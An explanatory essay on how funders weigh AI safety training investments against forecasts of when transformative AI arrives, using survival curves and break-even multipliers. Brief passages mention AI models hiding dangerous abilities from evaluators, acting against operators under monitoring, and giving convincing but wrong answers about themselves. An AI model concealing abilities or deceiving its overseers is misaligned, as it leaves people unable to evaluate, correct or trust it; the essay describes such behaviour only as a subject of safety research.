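# Funding AI safety talent when transformative AI may come soon

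## Talent investments and the deadline they face

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI under human control and stop it from causing catastrophic harm. The field is young, and charities and governments pay to bring people into it. With a few hundred thousand dollars, a charity could fund one student's PhD, put several people through a three-month research fellowship, each with an experienced mentor, help pay for the start-up package that lets a new professor open a laboratory, or help an experienced engineer move over from ordinary software work.

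These investments produce safety researchers at very different times. The fellows and the engineer may be doing safety research within a year. A student who starts a five-year PhD in 2027 finishes in 2032. If a charity funds a professor's position in 2027, the professor's first doctoral students graduate around 2034. Many people in the field think AI could transform the world before then, though nobody can say with any confidence whether it will.

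Two of the four investments have published prices. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* cover five years of tuition and fees, a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, the UK and Canada, and a $10,000 fund for travel and computing. The stipend and fund total $210,000 per student, before tuition and fees. MATS, a nonprofit that runs a 12-week fellowship in Berkeley and London, pays each fellow $6,400 a month and allows up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. Over the fellowship, that comes to roughly $18,000 in stipend and up to $44,000 in computing per person, excluding housing, meals, travel and the programme's staff. On these partial figures, the money for one doctoral student would support about three MATS fellows who use their whole computing allowance, or many more if they use little of it.

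The other two are harder to price. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered to fund academic start-up packages, but gave only one range for grants of every kind, from $50,000 to $5 million. For scale, the Computing Research Association put the median salary of an assistant professor of computer science in 2025 at $147,000 in private universities and $129,000 in public ones, not counting the cost of students or equipment. One research group leader in Germany received $1 million for his work on AI safety, according to the ELLIS Institute's *Coefficient Giving* announcement, though as a research grant rather than a start-up package. There is no standard sum for engineers. Applicants to Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* propose their own budgets.

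### What the work is, who employs people to do it, and who pays for their training

The central worry in AI safety is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals nobody gave it and harms people in doing so. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes alignment research as the study of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. Much of this research consists of experiments on existing language models. Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 research areas, including tests of whether a model can hide dangerous abilities from its evaluators, methods for interpreting a model's internal workings, and trials of monitoring systems meant to contain a model that acts against its operators. Other people in the field work on security or on governance, which covers laws, standards and company policy.

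Funders differ in which research they support. The Future of Life Institute pays for research on existential catastrophe, which it defines as a catastrophe that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. Research on preventing self-driving car collisions doesn't qualify unless it is part of a coherent plan for reducing existential risk.

AI safety researchers work at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at nonprofits such as Redwood Research, in university research groups, and at the technical institutes that governments have begun to set up. People move among these employers. Alexandra Souly, a past grant recipient whom Coefficient Giving profiles, was a software engineer at Microsoft when a grant paid for her master's degree in machine learning at University College London. She then interned at a safety research centre at the University of California,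 Berkeley, and went on to the AI Security Institute, where she tests frontier models for signs of misalignment.

Funders can disagree about whether a graduate's job means their money did any good. The Future of Life Institute believes that a fellow who joins a company racing towards human-level AI, even on its safety team, does net harm if the company isn't pushing for strong binding regulation. It asks fellows to promise half their gross pay to charity if they take such a job within two years of finishing, and it names five companies, including the three above. MATS, by contrast, recruits mentors from those three.

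The most prominent funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that operated until recently as Open Philanthropy (UC Santa Cruz, *Open call*, 2026). In a hiring notice, Coefficient Giving (2026) expected to give about $1 billion that year to AI safety and the prevention of biological catastrophe together. Its second notice from the same spring, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, gives a figure of roughly $1 billion for AI alone, from its main donor, Good Ventures. The notices don't quite match, but both indicate funding on the order of $1 billion. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, has funded doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers since 2021, but it is not taking fellowship applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme. Governments also contribute. The AI Security Institute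 leads a coalition that has put £27 million into alignment research.

A talent investment is spending meant to produce or recruit people who do AI safety work. In *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, Julian Hazell (2025), then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that employers compete for a small pool of people who can contribute from the first day, while many able applicants fail to get in because they lack training, contacts and knowledge of the field. Closing that gap is a reason for funders to pay for training as well as research.

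### The deadline

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI about as capable as people across the whole range of intellectual work. The threshold is blurry, and people may dispute whether AI has crossed it even after it has. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord mentions a *Nature* article that already counted the systems of early 2026 as AGI, though he would set the bar somewhat higher.

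Ord prefers to plan around transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Coefficient Giving's standard, which UC Santa Cruz reproduces, is a change at least as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. These thresholds differ, so a forecast for one can't simply be used for another.

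Transformative AI is a deadline because the research is supposed to influence how it arrives. Ord expects plans that come to fruition afterwards to be seriously disrupted, though that doesn't mean they will be worthless. A researcher who finishes training six months after the deadline might still find plenty to do. But a funder who is paying for people to make the arrival go well has to count mainly the work they do before it.

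An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. People often reduce it to a single year, which leaves out most of the information a funder needs. Ord gives transformative AI an even chance of arriving by 2038, but also about a one-in-ten chance of arriving within three years and about a one-in-ten chance of taking more than a century. A funder who planned only for 2038 would ignore both the early and the late possibilities.

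The matching term for an investment is its payoff horizon, the time from spending the money to when the person's work starts to have most of its value. It can be longer than the training, because a fellow who finishes a 12-week fellowship still has to find a job and settle into it. It can also be shorter, since doctoral students do research while they study. Three students in the Future of Life Institute's class of 2022, Stephen Casper, Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, co-wrote a 2023 paper on the limits of the main method for training chatbots with human feedback. The calculation depends heavily on how much of a PhD's value comes from papers like that one and how much comes from the researcher's work after the PhD.

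| Investment | Typical length | Who receives the money | What the funder hopes for |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD | Three to seven years | The student, and the university for tuition and fees | A researcher who can choose problems and eventually lead others |
| Short fellowship | Three to six months, full time | The fellow, and the programme that supplies mentors and computing | A newcomer ready for a safety job within about a year |
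| Professor's start-up package | First years of a new laboratory; first doctoral graduates after about seven years | The professor's laboratory, including its students and equipment | A lasting research group that trains one student after another |
| Recruiting an experienced engineer | Often three to six months of study, or none if an employer hires directly | The engineer, or the organisation that recruits and employs them | Skills the field lacks, usable almost at once |

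### The dispute over long training

People who doubt the value of long training first argue that it may finish too late. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, a student who started a PhD in 2027 will have spent the decisive years in training. Coefficient Giving wrote in its hiring notice that there were "quite plausibly only a few years" left to do the work, and 80,000 Hours (2025), a career advice nonprofit, called it plausible that AI companies would develop AGI by 2030.

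Short training also has advantages that don't depend on when transformative AI arrives. Hazell argues that a single three-month fellowship can transform a career at modest cost (he credits one with his own start) and that people who complete such programmes go on to train others. He bases this view on figures he saw inside Open Philanthropy, which outsiders can't check. The PhD itself also draws complaints. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* is by a writer who started one and quit, and who regularly dropped ideas for experiments because the computing power to run them seemed out of reach.

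Defenders of long training reply that the forecasts are too uncertain to justify giving up investments with larger returns. Ord considers the example of writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the expected value it would have had with no deadline. That is a smaller loss than he had once assumed. Ord takes early arrival seriously and wants governments to prepare for it, but he guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best option about half the time even after properly accounting for AI timelines.

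The larger return on funding a PhD is supposed to be a research lead, someone who can choose problems, set an agenda and supervise others. Adam Gleave argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that a shortage of research leads is one of the main things holding the field back. He thinks a doctorate is a strong way to learn to develop and judge research ideas, and that the usual alternatives, independent research and engineering jobs, tend to teach this much less well.

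The camps are closer on dates than they seem, and they disagree at least as much about what training does to people as about when transformative AI will arrive. Ord accepts that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, so each person who starts today counts for more. He also accepts that this can outweigh the risk of finishing too late. A funder could accept his whole forecast and still prefer fellowships, if they think five years at a good nonprofit produce just as capable a research lead as a PhD does. Another could expect transformative AI somewhat sooner than he does and still pay for PhDs, if most of the useful work happens during the degree.

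### The same question for a student, an adviser and a funder

A student deciding whether to apply for a PhD faces the same considerations but has only one career. Personal fit may matter far more to the student than anything else, and *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* advises thinking harder about how well one suits a particular PhD than about the median forecast. A career adviser helps many such people and can recommend different paths to them. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, Todd describes scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argues that a new graduate and a senior official need not plan for the same one.

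This section follows the funder's version. A funder can make several bets at once, so it has to decide how much to spend on each. It also has to consider the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens with the money and what would have happened without it. A gifted student with a university stipend may do the same PhD without a grant, so Coefficient Giving may turn down promising applicants who have equivalent support from elsewhere.

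A funder first estimates when transformative AI may arrive, as a probability distribution over future years. The funder can then calculate how much value a delay of one, five or seven years would lose, and how much better a person's work would have to become to make up for it. The next step is to examine each option's track record for how long its people take to become productive, how many stay in the field, and how many would have joined it without the funding. The funder divides the budget last, because the right share for PhDs depends on what the same money would have achieved in fellowships, laboratories and hiring.

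## How much time there is for training to pay off

Funders can use a survival curve to convert a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive into the chance that someone finishes training before then. If F(t) is the probability that transformative AI has arrived by date t, the survival curve is S(t) = 1 − F(t). It starts at 100% on the day of the forecast and can only fall. If a forecaster puts the chance of arrival by 2033 at 30%, that implies a 70% chance that a researcher who becomes productive in 2033 will be in time.

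The time left after training is easy to calculate from a given arrival date, but forecasters mean different things by "arrival". Their curves can therefore differ even where they agree about how AI will develop.

### Three forecasts of three different events

Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over the work of improving AI. He forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In March 2026 his median was 2030, as Ord reported, with a 10% chance that it would happen within one year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25. His forecast is for when AI first has this ability, which could happen inside one company before anyone outside has used the system.

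Ord forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, which he defines partly by its effect on the world. For this forecast, AI must both have the power to take over and double the rate of progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

The third forecast, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), comes from a panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts forecast whether, and when, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that happening before 2100 and, if it does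 happen, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

People often quote the 2050 figure without its condition. To get an ordinary forecast, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8: 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median then falls around 2057. (This is approximate, because it combines the median answers to two separate questions.)

The panel's event should come later than Kokotajlo's even if everyone agreed about the technology, because a company also has to sell the system, its price has to fall and a majority of experts has to accept that it qualifies. A funder worried about losing control of AI would probably want an earlier deadline than the panel's.

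For each forecast, the table shows the probability that transformative AI has not yet arrived at three dates. Kokotajlo's numbers are the most direct, because Ord breaks that forecast down by US presidential term: 28% in the current one, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. The other two rows are rough because they use straight lines between the published points.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | Not yet arrived at start of 2029 | Start of 2033 | Start of 2037 |
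|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 72% | 37% | 24% |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the rate of progress | about 90% | about 73% | about 56% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | about 96% | about 90% | about 84% |

A student who starts a five-year PhD in autumn 2027 will finish around the start of 2033. The chance of finishing in time is 37% under Kokotajlo's March forecast, about 73% under Ord's and about 90% under the panel's. For a newly funded professor whose first doctoral students graduate in mid-2034, the chances are about 32%, 67% and 88%. A fellow who is settled in a safety job by the start of 2028 has a better than 80% chance of being in time under each forecast.

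These curves also need updating as time passes. Kokotajlo's curve gave a 90% chance that such AI would not have arrived by March 2027. If it has not arrived by then, a funder who has learned nothing else would divide the later figures by 0.9, which raises the PhD student's 37% to 41%. In practice, funders would also adjust the figures for the many other things they learn in a year.

### Why the median year is a bad deadline

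A funder who treats a forecast's median date as a deadline assumes that training ending before it will certainly finish in time and that training ending after it will certainly finish too late. Ord's median is 2038, so the PhD that ends in 2032 would look completely safe, but his forecast implies roughly a one-in-four chance that it finishes too late. The median in Kokotajlo's March forecast is 2030, so the same PhD would look worthless, but his forecast implies a better than one-in-three chance that it finishes in time.

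The median also leaves out the spread of a forecast. A forecaster who is certain that the deadline falls between 2029 and 2031 could have the same 2030 median as Kokotajlo. She should never pay for a PhD that only becomes useful in 2033, but he might if the graduate would be good enough, because he thinks the deadline could come later.

The late years matter because a researcher who finishes training before the deadline keeps working until it arrives. The expected number of years of work before the deadline is the area under the survival curve from the day the person starts. For someone who starts in 2033, Kokotajlo's March numbers give about 3.6 years when joined with straight lines and cut off at 2051. The real curve probably sags below those lines, so the true figure is somewhat smaller. A funder who assumed a 2030 deadline would have counted zero years. About two-thirds of the total comes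 from 2037 onwards, in the cases where AI took much longer than he thought likely.

### What changed during 2026

Two weeks after Ord's essay, Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their median forecasts for top-expert AI about a year and a half earlier in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They moved them slightly earlier again in August. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also clarifies that the dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company slowing it down. For anyone who thinks a deliberate slowdown is likely, survival figures from these later forecasts are therefore too low.

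The large change came in November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent researchers into Anthropic for 11 weeks to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), they found that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

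Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo's March curve had put that chance at about 18%.

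His PhD student now looks much less likely to finish in time. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast from late November, Kokotajlo put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%. If the later part of his March curve kept its shape, then in about half of the cases where such AI had not arrived by 2029, it would not have arrived by 2033 either. The student's chance of finishing in time would then be at most a quarter.

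The METR finding is real evidence for a funder deciding how far to follow Kokotajlo, and it surprised people who already expected fast progress. Lifland and colleagues read it as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, and even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. But outsiders can't check the finding well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

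The forecasts built on the finding are also less independent than they seem. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated in several ways, and most gave 2027. Nearly all of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate measurements would be. The method that extrapolates Anthropic employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The forecasters published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the conclusion.

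Other people who follow the subject closely moved less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction but gave a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who has long argued for later dates, told Patel he sees about a 20% chance that AI will outclass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI research speeds itself up. His median for full automation is 2040. In March, Ord reported Erdil's date for the full automation of remote work as 2045, so Erdil may also have moved, if both dates refer to the same milestone. Even among researchers who fear the worst, most expect extreme danger within a few years rather than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

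Ord still gave 2038 as his median when he spoke to Wiblin (2026) in July, and said he couldn't rule out nine months. Both that interview and the panel's survey came before the METR report, so neither shows what Ord or the panel thinks of it.

AI experts have recently underestimated progress, which is a separate reason to shift the panel's curve slightly earlier. In spring, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR posted a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for one new model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the progress of the previous 18 months and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, people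 with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated it even more.

The panel's 2050 date may be off by less than its benchmark forecasts were. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because they consist of tidy tasks that a program can mark. He writes that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks in real work, and that the length of task AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts imply. If he's right, forecasters can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be roughly correct about when AI can do everybody's job.

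A funder in December 2026 therefore faces a wider range of forecasts than in March. The chance that a PhD ending in 2032 finishes before transformative AI arrives is below a quarter on Kokotajlo's latest view and perhaps 90% on the panel's older one. Zvi's career advice also applies to budgets. He considers a plan bad if it needs time beyond 2027, or if it fails when 2027 passes without transformative AI.

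### When AI learns the researcher's job

Training can also lose its value years before the deadline if AI learns to do the work people were trained for. Safety research is exposed to this because AI companies are trying hardest to automate work such as coding and running experiments.

The chance that a skill will still be useful in a given year therefore depends on the skill. In the August update, Brendan Halstead forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. He gave a 60% chance that it would arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. For a trainee whose main asset is programming, this means a 40% chance that the milestone won't have arrived by January 2030 and a 20% chance that it won't have arrived by January 2035. He made this forecast before the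 METR report and, like the others, assumed that nobody slows down.

Multiplying this curve by the one for transformative AI would treat the two events as independent, but the same progress drives both, so the result would be far too pessimistic. The effect of automation depends on the gap between them. If AI that can do the research leads to transformative AI within months, automation hardly shortens the time for training to pay off. If the gap lasts five years, a researcher could spend most of their career before transformative AI with skills that a machine supplies more cheaply.

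Reaching these milestones also may not end the need for human workers, because the milestones compare AI working alone with people working without AI. A company might prefer AI alone to people alone but still do best with both, in which case people who add something to the AI would remain worth training.

Some early experiments have tested automating safety research itself. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) make the case for automation in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They compare their result with the work of 28 human researchers but caution readers about the comparison, so a funder can't use it to estimate how many people such a system would replace. As the title indicates, the task was to reduce failures, which is valuable work but starts after somebody has decided what the problem is.

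Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on a less defined task. They gave the agents the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers judged the results and rejected both. This suggests that the agents fell short in the part of research that a PhD is supposed to teach. However, the study covered only two cases, the judges may have favoured their own way of answering the question, and AI companies have since released stronger models.

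The situation inside Anthropic was similar in autumn 2026. In informal polls, staff using its best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, The Indian Express reports, yet people still directed the work and used AI mostly as an assistant. Self-reports like these tend to overstate the gain, and METR estimated that AI had roughly doubled the pace of the company's overall progress. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

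The routine skills of setting up a known experiment, running variations on it, and fixing the code are likely to lose value first. Newcomers can learn these skills in a few months, and junior staff have traditionally been hired for them. Skill at choosing problems may become more valuable for a while. If an experiment that took a month now takes two days, researchers choose what to run many more times a year, so their judgment, good or bad, has more effect.

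Skill at checking AI's output may become more valuable too. Ord told Wiblin that he expects at least one blatant error per hour of conversation with a leading model, along with others that a non-specialist would miss, and he worries that models give answers the user will find convincing. This is a more serious problem in safety research than in most fields, because the system under suspicion may be the one writing the report, and leaving the checking to another copy of it would be reckless. Halstead thinks it plausible that problems with AI's alignment and reasoning will hold back the automation of coding more than limits in its technical skill. If so, people who can find and fix those problems would stay in demand longer than other researchers.

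AI may eventually match human judgement too, though. Part of that judgement is "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. The August update mentions preliminary results from a group called P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, matched human experts' taste on tasks with checkable answers. Ord doubts that this extends to deeper choices. He points out that before Claude Shannon invented information theory, nobody could pose the questions it answers, and he sees little sign that AI can open up a field in that way. The results and Ord's doubts could both be right, but most safety researchers don't invent fields, and AI that matched an ordinary expert's judgement would already remove much of the advantage that long training is meant to give.

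This is a problem for both kinds of training. A short fellowship that mainly teaches people to run experiments may be teaching a skill that will be useful for only two or three more years. A PhD aims to teach more durable skills but takes longer, and AI may have caught up with those too by the time the student finishes. What the training teaches therefore matters as well as how long it takes. Either kind of programme can have students choose research questions, defend their choices and look for mistakes in AI-generated work, but it can also let AI do too much of the work. Ord notes that researchers who hand a four-hour task to AI miss the understanding they would have gained by doing it themselves. Gaining that understanding is the reason a trainee is given the task.

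### Work after the deadline

The survival curve assigns no value to a researcher who finishes training after the deadline, which is too harsh. If work done after the deadline keeps a fraction r of its value, the expected share of value that survives is S + (1 − S) × r, where S is the survival curve's value. With r at one-fifth (a figure chosen only for illustration), the PhD student's 37% on Kokotajlo's March curve becomes about 50%. On the panel's curve, 90% becomes only 92%, so the assumption about late work matters most to people who expect AI early.

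There are decent reasons to put r above zero. AI would not take over every job as soon as it crossed the threshold. Ord compares a new superintelligent system to a brilliant new graduate, who lacks the experience, relationships and trust that senior work requires. He guesses that gaining these could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. During that time, people would still be deciding where to use such systems and how much to rely on them, and they would want advisers who understand how the systems fail.

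r also depends on how the arrival of transformative AI goes. If misaligned AI has taken control, a newly qualified safety researcher can do very little. If the first transformative systems turn out to be manageable, there may be years of work to do on keeping later ones manageable too. Kokotajlo expects humans to lose control within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially, so a funder who accepts both his dates and his pessimism should set r low. A funder who accepts his dates but expects the first systems to be fairly well behaved can set it higher.

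A slowdown would give training more time to pay off. Lifland and colleagues responded to their own forecast by calling for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If governments or companies held AI back for several years, many students now midway through a PhD would finish in time. The case for a pause also rests partly on having people to do safety research while it lasts.

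## Calculating what a training delay costs

In March 2023, Alex Lawsen, a career adviser at 80,000 Hours, estimated how much of a career's value a student would lose by starting it six years late. His post, *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, used a forecast from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. The users' median date for AGI was July 2027. They gave a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, roughly six years away, and a 9% chance that it had already arrived.

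So there was a 91% chance that the deadline was still ahead, and a 41% chance that it would still be ahead six years later. If work becomes worthless once AGI arrives, a career that starts six years late keeps 41/91 of its value, or 45%. To make up for the loss, the training would have to make the person's work about 2.2 times as valuable.

The forecast is now only of historical interest, and Lawsen warned readers at the time not to take it at face value. But his method works with any forecast. It divides the survival curve's value at the end of the delay by its value today. This is a shortcut because it counts whether the person starts before the deadline but leaves out how many years they can work before it.

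### A constant yearly risk

The shortcut is exact if transformative AI has the same chance of arriving every year and the career has no fixed end. Suppose a student finishes a PhD in 2032 and transformative AI hasn't arrived. She can still expect as many working years before it arrives as she could have expected in 2027. The delay therefore lowers the expected value of her career only because transformative AI might arrive before she finishes.

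If m is the median in years, the survival curve is S(t) = 2^(−t/m), which halves every m years. The expected working time of someone who starts after a delay D is the area under the curve from D onwards, or S(D) × m/ln 2. The factor m/ln 2 cancels when we compare two delays. That leaves a short formula for the break-even multiplier, which is how many times more valuable the person's work must become to justify the longer training:

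k = S(short delay) / S(long delay) = 2^((long delay − short delay)/m)

Someone choosing between a three-month fellowship and a five-year PhD would finish training 4.75 years later with the PhD. The medians in the table are roughly those of Kokotajlo, Ord and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in spring 2026. The panel's median is conditional on AGI arriving this century.

| Median | Chance of arrival each year | Fellow finishes in time | PhD student finishes in time | Break-even multiplier |
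|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years away | 16% | 96% | 42% | 2.28 |
| 12 years away | 5.6% | 99% | 75% | 1.32 |
| 24 years away | 2.8% | 99% | 87% | 1.15 |

Halving the median squares the multiplier. Cutting it from 24 years to 12 raises the multiplier from 1.15 to 1.32, but cutting it from four years to two would raise the multiplier from 2.28 to about 5.2. Kokotajlo's latest forecast is close to that last case.

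This helps with a disagreement under Lawsen's post. Tristan Cook objected that the title didn't follow from the reasoning. He argued that because forecasts had moved earlier, the best number of PhDs had probably fallen, so people should need a better personal fit to start one. Lawsen still thought personal fit matters much more, and doubted that anyone should decide centrally what fraction of people take each path. The table mostly supports Lawsen for medians of 12 years or more, since a good or bad supervisor could easily matter more than the difference between 1.15 and 1.32, but it supports Cook for medians of a few years. A funder can't really avoid the central decision, because it makes one whenever it allocates its budget.

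People who treat the median as a fixed date get different answers. Adam Gleave, in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, estimates that becoming a research lead takes about five years. He finds this unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years, but much better if it is ten years away, which would leave five years to contribute. If the deadline is exactly ten years away, the fellow gets 9.75 working years and the PhD graduate gets five, so the multiplier is 1.95, compared with 1.39 if ten years is the median and the yearly risk is constant.

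The same correction can change a closer decision. tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, considers a two-year master's degree in public policy that makes a person 40% more effective afterwards. With a fixed deadline at the end of 2033, the choice is between seven ordinary years and five years that are each worth 1.4 ordinary ones, which is a tie. With a spread of possible dates, the degree comes out slightly ahead, at least before adjusting for some periods mattering more than others.

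### Several forecasts at once

If a funder gives each of the three medians an equal chance of being right, the funder has to average what each route achieves across the medians before comparing the routes. Averaging the three multipliers instead, which gives 1.58, is a mistake.

If every working year before the deadline counts equally, the fellow can expect 5.5 years under the early forecast, 17.1 under the middle one and 34.4 under the late one, an average of 19.0. The PhD graduate can expect 2.4, 13.0 and 30.0 years, an average of 15.1. Dividing the fellow's average by the graduate's gives a multiplier of 1.26.

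A funder may instead care only about having a capable person available when transformative AI arrives, for example to test a dangerous system before a company releases it. On this view, even a decade of earlier work adds nothing. The fellow has finished training by the time transformative AI arrives in 98% of cases, and the PhD student in 68%, which gives a multiplier of 1.44.

The two answers differ because a late deadline allows many more years of work. The late forecast accounts for 60% of the fellow's expected working years and the early one for only about 10%, so the PhD student's heavy losses under the early forecast hardly affect the total. If we measure readiness instead, each forecast has a third of the weight.

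The shortcut always gives the readiness answer. That answer matches the count of working years when the yearly risk is constant, but with a mixture of forecasts the risk falls over time, because each year without transformative AI makes the early forecast less credible. The risk also falls in Lawsen's Metaculus figures, which include an 11% chance that AGI would take until after 2050. Joining his figures with straight lines and counting working years up to 2050 gives a multiplier of about 1.7 for his six-year delay, instead of 2.2.

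The better count depends on the work. Counting years suits research that builds on earlier research. Lawsen, replying to Todd, notes that people working just before AGI will have a much better picture of what it looks like, which is a reason to lean towards readiness.

Suppose a research lead is worth three ordinary researchers, and nobody who skips the PhD becomes a lead. To reach a multiplier of 1.26, about 13% of PhD students must then become research leads. For 1.44 the share is 22%, and with a four-year median it is 64%.

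The example makes several simplifications, and they don't all push in the same direction:

- **Retirement.** Careers end. If this person retires 40 years from now whatever happens, the multiplier for working years rises from 1.26 to 1.35, because the PhD uses up years that would have been productive even in a world without transformative AI.
- **Equal years.** A year of work counts the same whenever it happens. Todd objected to this in Lawsen's comments, because the field is growing and an additional person matters more while it is small.
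- **Work after the deadline.** It counts for nothing here. Giving it some value lowers the multiplier.
- **Cost.** The multiplier compares two routes for one person, while a funder compares two uses of money. If one PhD costs as much as three fellowships, the graduate has to be worth nearly four times as much as each fellow (3 × 1.26), assuming that none of these people would have done safety work without the grant.

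### What happens during the delay

In the calculation so far, the PhD student produces nothing for five years. Lawsen called that kind of model "badly wrong". He thinks a PhD is usually like an entry-level research job, although the first year or two of an American PhD can be mostly classes.

The estimate for the fellow also needs correcting, because someone who skips a PhD doesn't start at full productivity. Lawsen expects people on other paths to spend most of their first couple of years learning the basics. In his view, a PhD mostly replaces the most junior years of a career rather than delaying every later year by the same amount.

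Suppose the PhD student produces half as much useful safety research as a fully productive fellow, and that the fellow also spends two years at half output after the fellowship. Both half-output figures are invented, but they have a large effect on the calculation.

| Forecast | Original example | Student works at half output | Fellow also spends two years at half output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median 4 years away | 2.28 | 1.59 | 1.25 |
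| Median 12 years away | 1.32 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| Median 24 years away | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Equal credence, counting working years | 1.26 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| Equal credence, counting readiness | 1.44 | 1.21 | 1.10 |

With a four-year median, the PhD originally had to make a person's work 128% more valuable, but after both corrections the required increase is 25%. A funder who expects AI early should therefore care a lot about what a student will work on during the PhD, perhaps more than about the exact forecast.

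The correction applies only if the student does safety research. Lawsen cautions that a student isn't guaranteed relevant work, and Gleave thinks it's fine to spend the early part of a PhD on projects unrelated to safety. If the student's research contributes nothing to safety, the four-year figure in the last column goes back up to 1.94. The most advanced models are also harder to study at universities. This matters most if transformative AI arrives early, because Lawsen thinks an early arrival would probably come from scaling up systems like today's.

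The break-even multiplier also depends on what the fellow would have learned elsewhere. Gleave thinks a research engineer on a great team learns how to carry out experiments more quickly than a PhD student does. But leaders at AI companies often set the research agenda, so the engineer may get little practice at developing ideas. An independent researcher is free to develop ideas but often has no mentor, and may take six months to discover that an idea was bad when an experienced mentor could have given a useful opinion within a week. So the same PhD could easily be worth the delay for someone who would otherwise work alone, but not for someone with a good job offer.

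### Leaving before the end

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* argues that a PhD doesn't lock anyone in for six years, because a student who comes to expect transformative AI sooner, or gets a better offer, can leave. Lawsen says that leaving a PhD is easier than getting into one. Applying takes from a few days to a few weeks and costs around $80 per programme, and an applicant with an offer can wait until the autumn to decide. Someone who doesn't apply has to wait for the next annual round.

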